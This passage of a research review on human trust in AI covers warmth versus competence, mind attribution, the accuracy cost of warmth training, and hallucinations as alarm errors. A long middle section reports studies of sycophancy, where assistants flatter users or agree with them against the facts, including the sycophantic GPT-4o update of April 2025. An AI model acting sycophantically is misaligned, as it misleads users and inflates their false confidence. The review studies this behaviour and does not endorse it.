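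This result is consistent with the older finding, because when performance is equal, trust is nearly equal too, whatever people think of the partner's manner. But people also rated the machines as less competent. If trust fell by 0.70 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation drop in perceived ability, as Yu's correlation would suggest, a gap of 0.46 in competence would lower reported trust by about 0.32. The observed gap in trust is 0.11, and the upper end of its interval is 0.23. The studies that measured competence may have differed from those that measured trust. Alternatively, something about machines may make up for the poorer impression. Miederer and colleagues found signs of that, since customers appraised automated agents more favourably than human ones once differences in warmth, competence and human-likeness were held constant, perhaps because people credit machines with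 being quick and consistent.

The comparison of machines with people includes no studies of generative AI, because none met its inclusion criteria. The health experiments appeared between 2008 and 2023, and Qin, Nan and colleagues say future research should test whether language models change the results. Miederer and colleagues searched up to November 2025 and name ChatGPT as an example of the systems they mean, but they coded agents as physical or digital, not by whether a language model produced the replies. The pooled figures are therefore good evidence that manner affects opinions of chatbots in general. Experiments are needed to test whether it also affects opinions of a fluent assistant, where even the least friendly version converses well.

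### Warmth and competence in a language model

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied warmth and competence separately in the same chatbot. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and of competence, which covered capability and coherence. Fifty-eight people, mostly students, talked to it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Each person had 18 exchanges covering all nine combinations, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every two exchanges.

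| Change in the chatbot | Effect of competence on trust | Effect of warmth on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal to medium | +1.97 | +0.54 |
| Medium to maximal | +0.34 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Minimal to maximal | +2.31 | +0.60 |

Over the full range, competence had nearly four times the effect of warmth on trust. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human (+1.31), but competence had no detectable effect on how human it seemed. These results are the clearest support for the old ranking from any experiment that varied a language model's manner.

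This result depends heavily on the lowest competence level, however. A chatbot told to be minimally competent presumably gives obviously poor replies, and moving up from that level produced 85% of the gain in trust. People don't choose between a good assistant and a deliberately bad one, and the step from medium to maximal competence is probably closer to the differences between real products. That step raised trust by 0.34, less than the 0.54 from adding some warmth to a chatbot that had almost none. The experiment also measured how competent the replies seemed, not whether they were factually correct.

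A second group of 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that varied in empathy. Cognitive empathy, working out what someone feels, raised trust by about 0.5. Affective empathy, sharing the feeling, made the chatbot seem more human but did not affect trust. People may see a chatbot's ability to understand them as a sign that it is capable in general.

### Attributing a mind to ChatGPT

Human-like features change several beliefs about a system at once. Someone who hears a pleasant voice may conclude that the system has feelings, that it is clever, or both. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured these beliefs separately. They asked 410 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness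 and fear. On average, participants rated it 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. They also rated how conscious ChatGPT was, and 57% allowed at least some possibility that it was.

The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it were. When the advice contradicted their answer, they switched 58% of the time.

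People who thought ChatGPT more conscious did not take more of its advice (r = −0.10, with strong evidence against a positive correlation). Those who attributed more experience to it took slightly less advice, and those who attributed more intelligence to it took a good deal more. But people who thought ChatGPT more conscious did report more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25). Whether seeing a mind in ChatGPT appears to increase trust therefore depends on whether trust is measured by self-report or by behaviour.

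The health agents showed the same split, with better opinions but little change in use. One explanation is that human-like impressions mostly affect people's stated opinions of a system, while perceived ability affects how they use it. If so, the old ranking would still hold for reliance. The result from Colombatto and colleagues is limited support for this because they measured beliefs about minds without changing them, so people who see ChatGPT as clever may differ in other ways. The advice was also just a country's name, with no tone, whereas in ordinary use warmth comes in the same reply as the advice and may be harder to set aside.

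### What training for warmth does to accuracy

One premise of the ranking claim is that manner can vary without changing performance. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this premise on five language models, from a small open model to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

Researchers rewrote the model replies in 3,667 real exchanges between people and language models to make them warmer while keeping their content, then trained the models further on the rewritten replies. The trained models gave warmer replies, as measured by a score based on how much more likely a text is to follow the words "The friend said" than "The stranger said". The researchers then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers.

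The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original versions had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The increase given in the paper's summary is larger, at 10 to 30 points. When users added a false belief of their own to the question, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the original versions'.

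Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so the training had not simply damaged them. Their replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after allowing for length. Two models given the same training with cold, direct replies did not get worse in the same way, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals.

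The training replies kept the original content and changed only the tone, as a careful experimenter would do to vary manner alone, but the models still learned to give different answers. The premise that attributes can vary without changing performance therefore holds when someone rewrites a single reply by hand, but it failed for these models. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a smaller and less consistent effect, although errors still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. The warm versions of Gemini in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues may also have been less accurate than the cool ones, but nobody measured this.

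This also bears on the accuracy claim, because a warmer but less accurate assistant could easily be trusted more. The warmer version of each model was wrong more often, so in terms of the lens model, warmth would have negative validity among these models, though people use it as a mildly positive cue. Users would probably not notice the extra mistakes. Going by the small gap between ratings of right and wrong answers in *When Should I Trust This?*, 7.4 more wrong answers per hundred would lower the average accuracy rating by only about 0.01 points. Any gain in trust from warmth would be much larger than that.

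The experiment shows that the same training can make an assistant both friendlier and less reliable, and that standard tests would barely detect the change. It does not show that this trade-off is unavoidable. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their modest extra training did not reward correct answers. Companies can train for friendliness and accuracy together, and may lose much less reliability.

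### Factual advice and emotional support

Warmth seems to matter little when people want a fact. The country questions are the clearest example, and human-likeness also mattered far less than performance in the practical settings that Zhang and colleagues examined. Those settings included healthcare, but this is compatible with the sizeable effect of a warm manner in the health experiments, because health covers very different requests. Of the 31 studies that Qin, Nan and colleagues reviewed, 17 concerned mental health and only six concerned medical information or advice. The estimated effect of a warmer manner on opinions of the agent was 0.59 for mental health and 0.34 for information and advice. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

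The experiment with Gemini is also inconclusive. Kadambi and colleagues report in their summary that personal topics such as relationships amplified the effects of manner, but in their detailed results topic explained little of the variation, and no difference between topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about 15 people per topic in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

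A stronger reason to expect warmth to matter in emotional support is that it is part of the service. Someone who talks to an assistant after a bereavement wants comfort, and a kind reply gives more of it than a curt one. Hancock and colleagues would have counted kindness as an attribute, but here it is close to performance. Users can also judge the result, since they know whether they feel better, and the health experiments suggest that they often do. Trusting an assistant for comfort because it has given comfort before is therefore reasonably well calibrated.

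Even here, a more human manner is not always an advantage. Miederer and colleagues studied tasks that could hurt a customer's self-esteem, such as private tutoring, where a wrong answer can be embarrassing. People normally rated automated agents as less competent and less warm than human ones, but in these tasks the competence gap disappeared and the warmth gap narrowed. The researchers suggest that customers value an agent that cannot judge them. Both gaps grew when bystanders were likely to be around.

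Warmth may also have less effect when people know it comes from a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in text conversations designed to build closeness. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Closeness is not the same as trust. People also know that ChatGPT is not a person, so experiments that conceal the AI's identity probably overstate the benefit of warmth.

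The warm versions of the models in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests made more errors than the originals, and the gap grew from 6.8 to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Warmth therefore added the most errors when people would most want it. In real conversations, people also want comfort and facts together, as when someone writes that she has been crying all week and asks whether her new tablets could be the cause. She can tell whether the reply comforts her, but she has no way to tell from it whether the answer about the tablets is right.

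## Agreement and sycophancy

Suppose the woman with the new tablets had written that she was sure they were making her cry, and the assistant had replied "Yes, that's very likely". She could not have checked the answer, but she could have seen that it matched her own opinion, so agreement is a surface cue. It can also be evidence that the answer is correct, because an assistant that is usually right will usually agree with a user who is usually right.

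Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and neither is warmth, although training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic. Personalisation is also different, because it adapts answers to facts about the user, such as by suggesting lentils to a vegetarian. A useful test for sycophancy is whether the substance of an answer changes when only the user's opinion changes. For example, an assistant is being sycophantic if it changes its answer about a tax deadline from April to May because the user thinks it's in May.

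A single reply rarely reveals sycophancy. An assistant may give a correct answer sycophantically, by dropping its own wrong answer because the user insists on the right one. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) describes a benchmark, SycEval, that counts such cases separately from those where giving in leads to an error.

### How assistants become agreeable

The reward models used to train assistants learn from people's choices between pairs of replies, so they can learn to favor agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues described pairs of replies by 23 features and used these to predict people's choices. The predictions were correct for 71.3% of new pairs, compared with 72% for a large reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

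Later work gives human preferences a smaller role in explaining sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preferences, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. On average, people preferred somewhat more validating replies, but this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training and found that much of their sycophancy was present after training on large amounts of text and on example replies. Preference training often added little or nothing. If this also holds for commercial assistants, developers' choice of example replies may matter more than users' taste for agreement.

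### How sycophantic assistants are

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025. They studied social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than the user's factual claims. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

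The 51% could come from poor moral judgement instead of flattery, because a coin toss would have sided with the poster about as often and the test included no posters whom the forum had judged to be in the right. A related benchmark, ELEPHANT, provides stronger evidence of flattery. According to *When the market asks no price*, models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. A model that judged badly but consistently would support only one side.

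Factual questions raise the same problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to respond encouragingly whether the user suggests that films are getting longer or shorter. Test scores may understate the problem in everyday use. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi that models are more likely to give way to a challenge presented as conversational feedback than to one presented as an evaluation task.

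### Why a careful user trusts an assistant that agrees

A user doesn't have to be vain to trust an assistant more when it agrees with her. Suppose she asks yes-or-no questions and can't check the answers. She thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time), and she is 80% sure of her own answer to each question. If her errors and the assistant's are unrelated, the formula for how often they agree gives

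P(agree | good) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(agree | poor) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

By Bayes' rule, which gives the rational way to revise a belief on new evidence, one agreement raises her belief that the assistant is good from 0.50 to

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 0.60

Each agreement multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by 0.74/0.50, or 1.48. Five agreements on unrelated questions multiply them by 1.48⁵, or about 7.1, raising her belief from 0.50 to 0.88. One disagreement would instead lower it from 0.50 to 0.34.

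An assistant that always agrees with her brings her belief to the same 0.88, even if it knows nothing. An honest, good assistant would most likely agree with her on four questions out of five, which would bring her belief only to 0.71. She reasons correctly, but her calculation goes wrong because it assumes that every assistant is either good or poor and answers independently of her opinion.

Agreement also affects her confidence in her own answer. If she thinks the assistant is right 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%, its agreement should raise her confidence from 80% to 90%. But if the assistant always agrees, this increase is unjustified, because she is still right only 80% of the time.

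Agreement has no effect on the trust of a user who is guessing, but if a user is 95% sure, a single agreement raises her belief that the assistant is good to 0.63. Agreement therefore increases trust most among the most confident users, even if their confidence is misplaced.

The result changes if she considers that the assistant may be sycophantic. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to its being sycophantic, 45% to its being good and 45% to its being poor.

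| Agreements in a row | Belief that it is good, sycophancy not considered | Belief that it is good, sycophancy considered | Belief that it is sycophantic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

With this small suspicion, the first few agreements still raise her trust, but further agreement lowers it. If real users reason at all like this, the effect of sycophancy on trust should depend on whether it occurs to them that the assistant may be sycophantic, and heavy flattery would make this occur to them sooner.

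*The echo chamber in your pocket*, a United Nations University article, describes a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false beliefs when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot affirms too.

### Experiments in which agreement won trust

Cheng and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four situations from the Reddit forum and read a reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with the agreeing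 version.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the response (1–7) | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust, such as "capable" and "dependable" (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust, such as "truthful" and "has integrity" (0–7) | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using the model again (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right (1–7) | +2.07 | +1.03 |

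The researchers had fixed each version's verdict in advance, so the agreeing version was no better at judging conflicts than the disagreeing one, but people found it more capable. They also described the two versions as objective or fair about equally often, so most people probably did not suspect flattery.

The experiments don't show how much agreement adds compared with a neutral assistant. People may have rated the critical version lower for condemning them as much as they rated the agreeing version higher for its support. The agreeing version is realistic, since the researchers found that commercial models endorse people's actions about as often as it did, but the critical version is much harsher than most assistants. The experiments also measured whether people were willing to use the model again, not whether they did.

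*Science* later published the study. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the journal version had more than 2,400 participants in total. In another experiment, the researchers told people that the reply came from either a human or an AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, knowing that it came from an AI did not protect people from its influence on their judgement.

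Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference in political conversations, reported in the preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans either discussed gun control with GPT-4o or, as a control group, talked about cats and dogs. The GPT-4o used for gun control was told to validate participants' views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare with GPT-5, and the third also used Claude and Gemini.

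People preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones. They saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the others as highly biased. Agreement also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, as the calculation above predicts for someone who treats agreement as independent evidence. In the third experiment, which separated one-sided facts from validation, it was the facts that made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This suggests that sycophancy can change people's views without flattery, through which facts the assistant mentions. But perceived bias is only part of trust, and people may call a chatbot biased just because it argues against them.

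### Experiments in which agreement lost trust

In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) found that sycophancy lowered trust. She had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half were given ordinary ChatGPT, and half were given a version instructed always to agree with them. For each question, people gave an initial answer and then a final one. In between, they had to use the model for the first question and could choose whether to use it for the other two. In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people used the model and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

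That measure of reliance is hard to interpret. Following a model that always agrees means keeping one's own answer, so anyone who consulted it and didn't change their mind counted as trusting it. Carro excluded 70 other participants because they had not followed the instructions or because the sycophantic model had answered accurately when it should have agreed with them.

Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question, and self-reported trust in the sycophantic model fell significantly only among those participants. Of those who never learned the answers, 16 used and followed the model throughout, yet 15 of them called its answers unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve gave its agreement with their own beliefs as the reason. They relied on it without trusting it, as the paralegal did with her contract summary. Carro acknowledges that the model's agreement was highly exaggerated,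 and many participants attributed this to the unusual instructions or the customised version.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either adopted the participant's view or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either neutral or full of compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7.

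| | Kept presenting both sides | Adopted the person's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral manner | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary manner | 4.03 | 3.55 |

When a chatbot adopted the person's view, people saw it as more authentic if it was neutral and less authentic if it was complimentary, and their trust rose or fell with perceived authenticity. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but a rough calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that neither effect would be significant by itself. People also had trouble telling the two manners apart, rating the complimentary chatbots only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral ones.

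Participants' comments help to explain the ratings. Twenty-six people who talked to the complimentary chatbot that adopted their view were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Six people said they liked the chatbot's agreement when they felt their own arguments were good. One who had talked to the neutral chatbot that adopted his view thought it agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming. He was treating its agreement as an independent judgement, as the user does in the simple Bayesian calculation.

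### Whether people could notice the sycophancy

The experiments conflict less if people lose trust only when they notice that the agreement is automatic.

| Experiment | Signs of sycophancy | Compared with | Effect of agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues, own conflict | Few | A model that condemned the user | More trust |
| Rathje and colleagues | Few | A model that challenged the user | Seen as less biased |
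| Sun and Wang, neutral manner | Few | A balanced model | More trust, through authenticity |
| Sun and Wang, complimentary manner | Constant praise | A balanced model | Less trust, through authenticity |
| Carro | Exaggerated agreement, and correct answers for half | Ordinary ChatGPT | Less trust |

Some of this could be explained by what the studies compared sycophantic assistants with. The experiments by Cheng and by Rathje used an alternative that told people they were wrong or challenged them, which is unpleasant, while Carro used an assistant that was usually right. People may rate a sycophantic assistant above a critical one but below a competent one, whether or not they notice the sycophancy.

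Results from within single experiments are therefore better evidence, because the comparison stays the same. One example is Sun and Wang's result, and another comes from the imagined conflicts in the study by Cheng and colleagues, which also varied whether replies sounded machine-like or like a close friend. Agreement raised moral trust by 0.61 points in the machine-like style, but the estimated gain disappeared in the friendly style (0.61 − 0.63). The gain in willingness to use the model again shrank from 0.83 to 0.26. Friendliness may have made the agreement look less sincere, but it didn't change how strongly the agreement convinced people that they were in the right. Users may therefore trust a flattering assistant less and still believe what it tells them about themselves.

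Noticing sycophancy may not be enough to stop people relying on an assistant. In *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, learners who perceived more sycophancy in their AI tutor tended to regulate their own learning less and depend on AI more. These are associations, and dependent learners may have perceived more sycophancy because they saw more of the tutor's behaviour. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the effect of agreement on trust depends on the task and on how the assistant expresses agreement. The task matters partly because advice about a quarrel, like a credence good, may be bad without users ever finding out.

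### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on the 28th. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. This fits the account by Sharma and colleagues, in which training rewards whatever people approve of.

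OpenAI's checks before release did not stop it from launching a sycophantic model. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision. It now plans to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

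The case shows that a sycophantic model can pass a test of user approval outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about trust, because users who like a reply do not necessarily trust it, and OpenAI published no trust ratings. The account is also OpenAI's own explanation of its mistake, written within days, and the company describes its assessment of the causes as early. The case does not show that users grew suspicious as they used the model more. OpenAI reports only that, after two days of monitoring early use and internal signals, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

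### Performance or attribute?

Hancock and colleagues' 2011 coding scheme for robots has no obvious place for agreement. A meta-analyst could code it as a performance factor, under reliability, because users may take agreement as a sign that the assistant is right. It would also fit among the attributes, under personality as agreeableness, or under adaptability because the assistant adapts to the user. The choice could affect whether performance or attributes appear to matter more.

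When participants discussed conflicts in their own lives with a model that Cheng and colleagues had told to agree, their trust in its performance and its morals rose by almost the same amount (0.43 and 0.45). They seem to have taken agreement as a sign of both competence and good character.

The lens model gives a reason to classify agreement by its cause, even though users see the same "yes" whatever the cause. If an assistant answers independently, its agreement with an informed user is a valid but weak cue to its accuracy. In the example of the good and poor assistants, the correlation between being good and agreeing on any one question is about 0.25. If the assistant agrees because of what the user said, its agreement is not a valid cue to accuracy and belongs in the same category as manner.

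Meta-analysts could therefore code agreement separately and record whether it depended on the user's stated opinion. If they counted all agreement as performance, a sycophantic assistant that gained more trust would strengthen the ranking claim without answering more questions correctly. The perception claim would also hold, since people rate the agreeing assistant as more capable, so only testing the accuracy claim would reveal the problem.

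Users can roughly make the same distinction by asking without revealing their opinion. In the example, an assistant that knew nothing about the subject and couldn't see the user's opinion would agree with her only about half the time. This method doesn't help a user who is guessing herself, and it is harder to use for a personal quarrel, because the way she tells the story usually reveals her side.

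## Hallucinations compared with misses and false alarms

Hancock and colleagues counted a robot's failure rate and its number of false alarms as performance factors. Much of the older research on machine errors concerns alarms and detectors, which can either miss something or raise a false alarm. A hallucination is also a performance failure, but those results apply to it only if it resembles one of these two errors and users notice it about as often.

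### The two errors of an alarm

Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine decides, from uncertain evidence, whether something is there. If there is a fire, a smoke alarm sounding is a hit and staying silent is a miss. If there is no fire, sounding is a false alarm and staying silent is a correct rejection.

An alarm's designer chooses a threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the alarm sounds. Suppose a detector checks a pump 1,000 times, and the pump is faulty in 100 of those checks. The detector's readings average 0 when the pump is healthy and 2 when it is faulty, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

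| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 93 | 7 | 278 | 622 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 757 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 60 | 840 | 53% |

Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. Only a better sensor can reduce both misses and false alarms. At a threshold of 1.0, the detector misses 16% of faulty pumps and gives false alarms on 16% of healthy ones. Most of its alarms are false because faults are rare.

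In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler describe two ways operators respond to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance is the tendency to hold back while none does. Since "reliance" usually has a wider meaning in research on assistants, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second tendency. Ideally, compliance would depend only on the share of alarms that are real (37% at the middle threshold), and reliance on silence only on how often silence is safe (98%). False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance on silence.

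### Whether false alarms do more damage

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report they published as a journal article the next year. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge went out of range. A fault occurred in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no aid, and the others heard a synthesised voice announce faults. The voice made no errors for one group. For the other two, it made 32 errors in the 80 trials, all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other, and the researchers told participants which kind to expect.

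The comparison was fair in one important respect. The false-alarm-prone aid was right in 40 of the 72 cases where it raised an alarm, and the miss-prone aid was right in 40 of the 72 cases where it stayed silent.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to report a fault (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Skill at telling faults from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
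| Agreed with a correct alarm | | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a correct silence | | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with the aid when it was wrong | | | 35% | 5% |

People with the false-alarm aid were slower and less accurate on the gauge than people with no aid. The miss-prone aid did not significantly harm gauge performance. Both faulty aids hurt performance on the joystick task, where average error was 243 with the false-alarm aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other groups. The difference between the two faulty aids was not significant.

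False alarms also reduced reliance on the aid's silence, while misses reduced only that reliance. The false-alarm aid never missed a fault, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was quiet. But their joystick performance during quiet periods was worse than that of people with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more damage because people notice them immediately, whereas they may notice a miss late or never. They also suggest that the interruptions alone may have hurt performance, since the false-alarm-prone aid gave 72 alerts and the miss-prone aid gave eight. With only about eight people in each group, and faults far more common than in a real plant, the experiment cannot show that false alarms are always worse. Later work that varied both an aid's reliability and its type of error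 supports a weaker version of the distinction, in which false alarms mainly disrupt compliance and misses mainly disrupt reliance on the aid's silence.

### Where a hallucination fits

An assistant's errors can be sorted into misses and false alarms in two ways. The first treats each statement as an alarm that signals a fact, so a statement that matches no fact is a false alarm, and a fact the assistant should have stated but didn't is a miss. The second treats an expression of doubt as the alarm and an unqualified answer as silence, so the fault to detect is an error in the assistant's own answer. The table applies both to some difficult cases, assuming that the assistant expresses no doubt in any of the wrong answers.

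| What the assistant does | Statements as alarms | Doubts as alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invents a court ruling | False alarm | Miss |
| Gives a dose of 10 ml when the right one is 5 ml | False alarm and miss | Miss |
| Gives the right dose but omits that it is unsafe with another medicine | Miss | Miss |
| Refuses a question it would have got right | Miss | False alarm |
| Refuses a question it would have got wrong | Miss | Hit |

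Treating statements as alarms works best for the invented ruling. It counts the wrong dose twice, as a false alarm and a miss, because the assistant stated a false figure and left out the true one. It also provides no false-alarm rate, which requires counting correct rejections, and nobody can count the rulings an assistant did not invent. Omitted warnings are similarly hard to count, because every answer leaves out countless true statements and someone has to decide which ones mattered. Sensible and needless refusals both count as misses, although only the needless ones are mistakes.

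A false alarm draws the operator's attention to the gauge, where she can see that nothing is wrong, but an invented ruling with a name and date looks like evidence, so the reader has less reason to check it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people looked at the address behind only one citation in ten.

Treating an assistant's doubts as alarms handles refusals correctly but doesn't capture the harm of a wrong answer. When an alarm misses a fault, the operator is no worse informed than if she had no alarm, whereas an assistant that fails to flag its own mistake has also supplied the mistake. In Dixon and colleagues' study, people with a miss-prone aid spotted faults about as well as people without an aid. In the car-choice experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people using the model did far worse than people using web search on the choice the model tended to get wrong.

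Treating an assistant's expressed doubts as alarms is probably the more useful comparison for predicting trust, because an unhedged hallucination looks to the user just like an unhedged correct answer. If the alarm findings carried over, needless hedges should damage trust more than unflagged errors. The evidence from language models, if anything, suggests the opposite. In the 50-round game by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, people recovered faster from needless doubt than from false certainty. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game and found that even a few wrong answers with inaccurate confidence damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. One reason for the difference may be that a needless hedge takes a second to read, while a needless alarm pulls an operator away from another task.

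### How many errors the user sees

An operator who inspects the equipment after every alarm will see all the false alarms. But if an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and its user checks one in five at random, he will see about two of the errors, and there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that he will see none. If he checks one in 20, the chance of seeing none is 60%. Users may check even less often than one in five. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66% of employees relied on it without checking its accuracy.

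A user who checks 20 of an assistant's 100 answers and finds two errors can correctly estimate its accuracy at 90%. But if he counts the 80 unchecked answers as correct because nothing seemed wrong with them, his estimate will be 98%. The operator doesn't have this problem with false alarms, although she does with misses that have no visible consequence.

Reading an answer carefully is also a poor substitute for checking it. Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, with step-by-step reasoning. They left some of the reasoning intact and planted a single kind of error in the rest. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

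| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Left out a key step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Included an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Compared with intact reasoning, trust was 0.15 to 0.20 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of people who reported an error, whichever error it was. The main reason an omission reduced trust only slightly was therefore that most people didn't notice it. The direction of causation is uncertain, because people who disagreed with a verdict may have looked harder for faults or been more willing to report one.

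People still missed a third of the invented details, even though they had been told in the question that there might be an error and the details did not match a picture and text in front of them. A user reading about an invented ruling has no such picture to compare it with. If the user who checks 20 answers only reads them, then at these detection rates he will flag about 1.3 of the two wrong answers and 2.8 of the 18 right ones, so most of the answers he flags will be correct.

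In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became less able to recognise chatbots' errors as the answers grew more plausible and fluent. Jones and colleagues found that their models were more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones, but only among participants who were already very confident of their own view. Less confident participants found arguments for false answers at least as persuasive.

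### Failures at easy tasks

Errors that are obvious without checking can affect trust beyond the task where they occur. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Wiegmann and by Madhavan and colleagues on how the obviousness of an automated aid's errors changes people's dependence on it. In the 2006 experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, people searched for targets with an imperfect aid. Those whose aid failed on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more, even on difficult targets, than those whose aid failed only on difficult ones. This hurt their own performance. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, which is another reason to doubt that false alarms are generally worse.

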